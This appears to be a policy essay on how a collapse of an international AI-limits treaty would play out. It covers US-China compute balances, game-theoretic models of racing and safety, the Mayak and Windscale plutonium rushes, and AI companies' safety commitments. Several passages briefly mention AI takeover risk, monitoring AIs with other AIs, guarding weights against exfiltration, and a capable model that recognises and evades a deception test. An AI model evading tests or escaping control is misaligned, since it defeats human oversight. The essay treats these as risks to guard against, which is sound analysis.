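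The forecast was only one cause of the war. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and the United States wanted it to withdraw. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil, about four-fifths of which came from America. The Japanese navy had less than two years' supply of oil. German victories had also left the British, French and Dutch colonies in Asia weakly defended. The falling ratio explains the timing of the attack better than the decision to fight, and the shrinking oil supply by itself set a similar deadline.

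The limits had also lapsed nearly five years before the attack, so the case shows what a slower builder may do after it has left a treaty and seen how fast its rival can build. It doesn't show that unequal speed wrecks a treaty still in force. Katō's reasoning was sound in 1922, but his successors abandoned it.

### The United States and China

A comparison for AI has to separate a race of weeks or months from one of years. The United States has better models to restart from. From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI's capabilities index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind.

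Other measures make the gap look smaller. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the performance gap fell to 6% in June, from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave about 3%. Nobody can convert these percentages into months. The trend may also have reversed. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that the lag could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

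A short lead matters most if the leader's models can disable the other side's data centres, so hacking ability is worth looking at separately. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, performed significantly below the newest frontier models.

A treaty could erase much of the United States' lead in AI models. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026. If both governments deleted their closed models, they would restart from the same public ones, and the United States would keep only its engineers' knowledge of how to improve on them.

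The American advantage in chips is larger. The United States has around three-quarters of the world's AI compute, and China has roughly a tenth. The gap in new production is even wider. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a projection that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and lobbies for tighter export controls, so it has an interest in this comparison, but its explanation fits the facts. China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines and does not make fast memory in large quantities.

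A treaty that destroyed chips but left the factories running would widen the American lead, because American companies would replace their chips much sooner than Chinese ones. That advantage depends on Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of these chips. A crisis over the island is one of the likelier reasons for a race to restart, and it could also stop those plants. The United States would then have its existing chips and a much smaller output from factories elsewhere, while China would have whatever its own older machines could make.

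Power and construction matter little in a race of a few months if the data centres are already standing. Over several years they probably favour China, which generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. 1a3orn, the blogger who criticized Plan A, says China also makes more transformers, power plants, batteries, industrial robots and older types of chip. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, estimates that a large data centre takes about 24 months from approval to operation in the United States and 42 in Germany. China is not among the ten countries it covers. The paper also warns that grid shortages, permits and local opposition are slowing American projects. In a crisis, a government could override permit rules and local opposition more easily than it could build power stations.

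American and Chinese researchers are hard to rank. Anthropic calls the talent in Chinese laboratories world-class. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. Having many capable teams would make a restart harder to monitor or sabotage, but it could also spread scarce chips thinly. Chinese teams have more practice at getting results from few chips, which would help if a treaty had destroyed most chips. But Anthropic says they have also relied on distilling American models, and in a race they would have no new ones to copy.

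| Factor | Race of weeks or months | Race of several years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored models | United States | Fades |
| Installed chips | United States, by a wide margin | Fades as chips wear out |
| Chip factories | Little effect | United States, if Taiwan's plants keep working |
| Power and construction | Little effect | Probably China |
| Researchers | Roughly even | Roughly even |

China would thus be the slow side in a quick restart, with more to gain from a hidden project. A first strike looks less useful to China, because its forces would struggle to reach dozens of American data centres. Over a longer period, the United States could become the nervous side if its leaders came to believe that Chinese industry would eventually win. The blog Bayesian Investor quotes an essay, *Freeing Thucydides*, on this problem. A rising state cannot guarantee that it will keep its promises once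 it is stronger, so a declining one may prefer to fight while it still can. The essay expresses hope that powerful AI could enforce promises between them, but the blogger expects AI's enforcement abilities to be weak when Plan A would need them.

Speed also affects who wants a treaty. Astral Codex Ten argues that an enforced tie would suit China because it is losing the race. 1a3orn doubts that Chinese leaders see themselves as losing. An author from the AI Futures Project conceded that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal, and the United States would have more.

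### What a collapse of Plan A would do to the balance

Plan A would shift the balance of compute, but the shift would reverse if the deal collapsed. Forethought reports that, in the scenario, the United States would have 35% of the world's running compute in 2040, China 20% and everyone else 45%. Countries would also keep some chips in storage, out of reach of mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would hold 80% of the stored chips, China 8% and the rest of the world 12%, about the same shares as before the deal.

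The United States would therefore have 1.75 times as much compute as China while the deal lasted, which Forethought rounds to two, and 10 times as much after both sides had destroyed the rest. By the AI Futures Project's rule that ten times the compute makes a burst of AI progress five times faster, the United States would need about two-thirds as long as China to make the same progress during the deal, and a fifth as long after the destruction.

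*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, explains that the stored chips should mirror the balance of power before the deal, so that both sides could return to a status quo agreed in advance. That might help persuade Washington to negotiate, but it gives the two governments different incentives to carry out the threat to destroy everything. If the United States cheated, China would have to choose between racing at a disadvantage of 1.75 to 1 and carrying out its threat, which would leave it racing at 10 to 1, so the threat would not be very believable. The United States would improve its relative position almost sixfold by ending the deal, and an American government that saw China as its main danger might look for a reason to do so.

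Plan A makes companies publish their training methods, so Chinese developers would no longer be behind on algorithms, and China would keep this large gain after a collapse. If the whole seven-month lag came from worse methods, and methods improve between threefold and tenfold a year, closing it would be worth about as much as having two to four times the compute. On that basis, the effective American advantage is now between 19 and 38 to 1, and after a collapse with destruction it would be 10 to 1. This is an upper estimate of China's gain, because some of the present lag comes from having fewer chips.

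China would thus end up better placed than it is today even if the destruction worked. Forethought expects China to have caught up in chip technology as well, and fears that its industrial strength could then make it dominant. Forethought still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would raise the risk of Chinese dominance, but would prefer a version that did more to preserve the present balance.

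One way to do that is to publish less. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* considers a variant in which auditors and selected researchers see companies' methods in isolation and release only agreed safety information. The co-author estimates that this would cut the share of progress usable by covert projects from 38% to 24%, but would also cut the share of safety-relevant information available to the wider world from 90% to 40%. Outsiders would then find it much harder to judge whether the permitted models were safe.

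### Evening out the rebuilding times

Storing chips in a fixed ratio does not fix the difference in rebuilding times. In the earlier example, training a model with 10²⁷ operations took 58 days on 500,000 H100-equivalents. The table applies Plan A's storage shares to the same run.

| World total in storage | Run on the American share | Run on the Chinese share | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
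| 5 million H100-equivalents | 7 days | 73 days | About two months |
| 1 million | 37 days | 366 days | About eleven months |

The ratio is 10 to 1 in both rows, but the slow side is much further behind when less is in storage, so an unequal ratio matters more when the limits are deeper.

Matched storage would give each side the same number of chips and roughly the same training time. If China stored 400,000, the United States would have to give up nine-tenths of the 4 million it would otherwise keep, which few American governments would accept. Matching would also fail if the factories stayed open. At the 2025 rate of sales, chipmakers would make another 400,000 in about twelve days, mostly for American buyers. Matched storage therefore needs a cap on production and some way to confirm that neither side has chips elsewhere.

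Staggered limits would leave the numbers unequal but make the faster side's chips take longer to bring back into use. With 5 million chips in storage, the United States could keep its 4 million in a condition that took about two months longer to install, for instance by storing them apart from their servers and network equipment. The two governments would then need about the same time to train their first forbidden models. But the United States would still have ten times the compute afterward, and a government might shorten the extra installation time by hiring more people. Staggered limits would help most if the first model were the one that mattered, as it would be if both sides mainly wanted to restore a deterrent.

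A simpler correction to Plan A would be to store chips in the same ratio as the ones in use. If both ratios were 1.75 to 1, destroying the running chips would not change the balance between the United States and China, so neither would gain an advantage by triggering the destruction. But the United States would permanently give up its old lead. The stored ratio could move gradually from 10 to 1 towards 1.75 to 1 over the course of the deal, but then an American government that distrusted the deal would have a reason to leave early.

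Governments would need to revise whatever ratio they chose as their industries changed, and the naval treaties suggest that this is hard. In 1930 the London conference raised Japan's allowance for cruisers, destroyers and submarines combined to about 70% of the American one, but left heavy cruisers at about 60%. The Japanese navy's general staff had opposed the compromise, and that November a nationalist shot Hamaguchi Osachi, the prime minister who had accepted it.

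## Safety shortcuts in a crash AI programme

Evening out the rebuilding times would keep a race close, and a close race puts the most pressure on safety work. In the earlier example, a state that answered a secret restart with a 60-day rebuild finished 25 days behind. Post-training and testing took 45 of those 60 days, so its leaders could close the gap by dropping a little over half of that work. The rival government would know this and might drop some of its own tests to stay ahead.

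### A model of racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a game in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

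A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, sets how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so at µ = 2 the range of capability is twice the largest gain from recklessness.

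Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, e is 1, and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up would overtake it with a level just under 0.2, because a nearly 20% chance of success is better than a certain loss. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety until the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking. This happens at 0.3, where the runner-up could win only by taking no precautions at all, and the risk of disaster is then 70%. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

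The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with e = 1.

| Teams and range of capability | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Five teams, µ = 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Adding teams makes a disaster more likely in every column here, though it lowers the risk when teams know only their own capability and µ is very large. Disaster is also more likely when teams know how close the race is, because that knowledge gives them more reason to cut corners. This is a drawback for a treaty that relies on inspection, because after a collapse each government would know how close the other was.

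The enmity between competitors matters as much as how many there are. In a crisis, each government would probably merge its AI companies into one national programme. If that changed the race from five companies with an enmity of 0.5 to two states with an enmity of 1, the risk at µ = 2 with full knowledge would fall only from 45% to 42%.

### What later models change

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Their decisiveness parameter measures how reliably a small lead turns into a win. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 65% at 6 and 88% at 20. In the case they plot, full knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, full knowledge is safer because states that learn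 they are far apart compete less, which outweighs the added danger when they learn they are close. Inspectors' knowledge would therefore add to the danger mainly if leaders thought a lead of a few days would decide the race.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can wait until they understand a technology better. A state waits if it is far behind or only moderately hostile. A very hostile state that is fairly close behind gambles on a risky version, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. This result favours making rebuilding times more equal, whereas a wider gap is safer in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Which is right depends on whether the trailing state would rather gamble than lose.

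*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, the firms shift towards speed. They may race even when they expect the result to be worse than nothing, because a disaster caused by a rival would hit them anyway. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* adds that giving firms more resources can make a race with few competitors safer, because they then have enough for both speed and safety. A treaty that left two states with very few chips might therefore leave them little for safety.

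Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares two cases. In the first, three competing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. In the second, the laboratories follow a common rule on how much compute goes to research, and they take 69 months with about a 4% chance of catastrophe. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project's scenario, so the gap between the two cases is an illustration, not a forecast.

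*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence from the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. Each round, a safe choice moved a player one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half but raised the chance of a setback at the end. Contrary to the preregistered hypotheses, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and neither did a player's general attitude to risk. In an exploratory analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was statistically borderline. The setbacks hit only the player who took the risk, so the experiment doesn't test how people behave when a disaster would be shared.

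### Plutonium at Mayak and Windscale

The Soviet Union began building Mayak, its first plutonium plant, in the southern Urals in May 1946. The first reactor started in June 1948, and the country tested a bomb in August 1949. In early 1949, when fuel channels in the reactor were leaking, managers had workers remove the fuel for reuse because the country had too little uranium for a new load. Many of the workers received large doses of radiation.

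*Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation* reports that average external doses at the plant stayed around 200 milligray a year or higher until 1953, compared with no more than 5 in recent decades. Workers had no personal breathing protection against plutonium dust until 1958. *The effects of chronic diseases on plutonium urinary excretion in former workers* reports that later studies of more than 25,000 workers found that cancers of the lung, liver and bone rose with dose.

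The plant also exposed people downstream to radiation. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009) describes how it released liquid waste into the Techa river from 1949 to 1956. About 23,500 people lived in 41 villages along the river. The authorities moved about 7,500 people away between 1953 and 1960, after average doses of 35 to 1,700 millisieverts. Natural background radiation gives most people two or three millisieverts a year. In September 1957 a waste tank exploded, and the authorities evacuated another 10,200 people.

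Haste explains only part of this. The *Eurados review of retrospective dosimetry techniques for internal exposures to ionising radiation* also attributes it to imperfect processes, poor protective equipment and ignorance of radiation's effects on the body. About 98% of the radioactivity entered the river between December 1949 and November 1951, after the first bomb test, when the Soviet Union was building up an arsenal.

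The link to a deadline is clearer in Britain, which made plutonium in two air-cooled reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England. In 1950 the first reactor's fuel cartridges needed changes, and there was no time to send them back to the factory, so staff trimmed about a million cooling fins on site (Lowry 2017, drawing on the official history). A few years later the government wanted a hydrogen bomb before a test ban, which it expected from 1958. There was no time to build a reactor to make tritium, an ingredient of the bomb, so engineers put lithium-magnesium cartridges, which burn easily, into the first Windscale reactor. They then cut the cooling fins down further to make tritium faster. Managers overrode warnings from technical staff.

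The reactor at Windscale caught fire in October 1957. *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* (McNally, Wakeford and colleagues, 2024) reports that the fire released 1,800 terabecquerels of radioactive iodine. The authorities banned local milk for about six weeks and poured away some three million litres. The study found no excess of thyroid cancer from 1981 to 2020 among people who had been young children in the more contaminated areas, but only five of them had the disease, so it could have missed a modest increase. Estimates from radiation models put total deaths from the fire at around 100.

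The official inquiry blamed operators for reheating the core too soon and too fast during a procedure to release energy stored in the graphite. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Lorna Arnold, the official historian, thought the accident had already become inevitable. The operators' written instructions for the procedure were a memo of under a hundred words. The designers also knew little about how graphite behaves under radiation, and might have learned more with more time. Despite the rush, the chimneys were topped with costly filters because Sir John Cockcroft, who led the research side, had insisted on them. Colleagues called the filters his follies, but they caught most of the radioactive dust.

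Britain rushed production at Windscale because it expected an agreement to ban nuclear tests. Governments negotiating limits on AI might likewise rush to finish a training run before the limits took effect, and cut safety testing short.

### What AI companies have said and done

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, and to stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework describes its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, since they would do little for society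 if only one company adopted them.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach a dangerous equilibrium in small steps, with each lowering its safety a little in response to the others. These clauses permit such steps, and although OpenAI's conditions would slow the process, they depend on knowing what the rival has done. If a government restarted its programme in secret, its rival would have to guess which safeguards it had kept.

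Testing also appears to be under pressure. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. Two months is longer than the 45 days allotted to all post-training in the rebuilding example. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, which is plausible but hard for outsiders to check.

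In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that such one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic's six-week delay that November shows that a company can still slow down alone, at least briefly.

Company leaders have also asked for a common pace. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported Amodei's September 2026 call to slow frontier AI development. On 29 September, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. In Gan's model, requiring every laboratory to use a quarter of its compute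 for safety would cut the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%.

### Restarting after a pause

A rebuild would have problems that ordinary competition does not. People who had tested frontier models would be out of practice, and some would have left the field. Those who kept working on permitted models would have spent years on systems whose faults they already knew.

The safety methods would also come from those older models. At Windscale, engineers had placed the thermometers to suit the original fuel, so after the changes the thermometers missed the hottest parts of the core. Similarly, a test that reliably catches deception in a 2026 model might fail on a more capable model that recognizes it as a test.

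The first new model could also be a large jump. If efficiency kept improving at the earlier rate of threefold a year, a four-year pause would make a training run the size of the last one worth 81 times as much compute. Had companies released a model after each threefold gain, testers would have seen three intermediate models first. A state in a race would have little reason to train those models, and after a collapse it might have only days between generations under Plan A's compute growth.

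In Gan's example, three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the capability gain, which takes about 3 of the 18 months.

### When the time gained would be worth it

The case for a pause is that researchers could use it to make a later race safer. In the model Fudenberg and Koh use, safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, while companies can stop developing their AI systems. If those systems are a year of full-speed development ahead of what is safe, and safety knowledge advances at half that speed, a two-year pause closes the gap.

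Plan A would halt AI at the level of the best human experts for roughly ten years. For that period, Astral Codex Ten describes guarded data centres with network links so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch the systems, and researchers would build misaligned models on purpose to study them. If the deal collapsed after that, both sides would know much more about controlling AI than they do now. Astral Codex Ten also argues against waiting indefinitely, because other dangers that AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, add up in the meantime.

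Whether this outweighs a faster race depends first on how much of the work carries over to new models. In Gan's example, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Suppose a race without a pause takes 18 months, and one after a pause takes 3, because chips and methods have piled up. Safety researchers then lose 15 months of work during the race. The pause makes up for this if

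length of pause × share of the work that carries over > 15 months

The table shows the danger at the last stage of the race compared with having had no pause, where 1 means no change.

| Length of pause | Half carries over | A quarter | A tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 5 years | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 years | 0.02 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The figures assume that safety research goes as fast during the pause as it would in a race, and they leave out the extra danger of a sudden jump in capability. They also leave out one advantage of a fast race, which is that dangerous systems run for less time before it ends.

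A halt that froze the number of chips would need less of the work to carry over to be worth it. If the later race took 12 months instead of 3, researchers would lose only 6 months, so a two-year pause would be worth it if a quarter of the work carried over. But researchers under such a halt would have only old models to study, so less might carry over. Plan A would give them much better models, but the race would be much faster if the plan failed. Limits that lasted ten years would be worth it if 15% of the work carried over, even if their collapse left no time for safety work.

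Developers would also have to use the methods during the race, which is more likely if the methods take little time. In the game that Armstrong and colleagues describe, halving how much precautions slow a team down has the same effect as doubling µ from 2 to 4, which lowers the risk from 42% to 23% with two teams and full knowledge. Research that makes tests and safeguards faster would therefore be worth more in a collapse than research that produces thorough but slow ones.

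Both sides need safety methods, because a disaster caused by either would harm both. These methods would be easiest to share before the limits collapse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would promote secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. Sharing might also help a pause last. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, find that a leading state can sometimes persuade a trailing one to give up a dangerous technology by sharing other discoveries.

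Better safety can also lead governments to take more risk. Suppose a powerful system has a 40% chance of causing a disaster, so both governments prefer a weaker one with a 5% chance. If research cuts the 40% to 15%, one government may now choose the powerful system, which raises the world's risk from 5% to 15%. Stafford and colleagues find that this can happen until a technology is fairly safe, after which any further improvement lowers the total risk. In this example, a race that used the powerful system would be safer than one that did not only if research during the pause had cut that system's risk below 5%.
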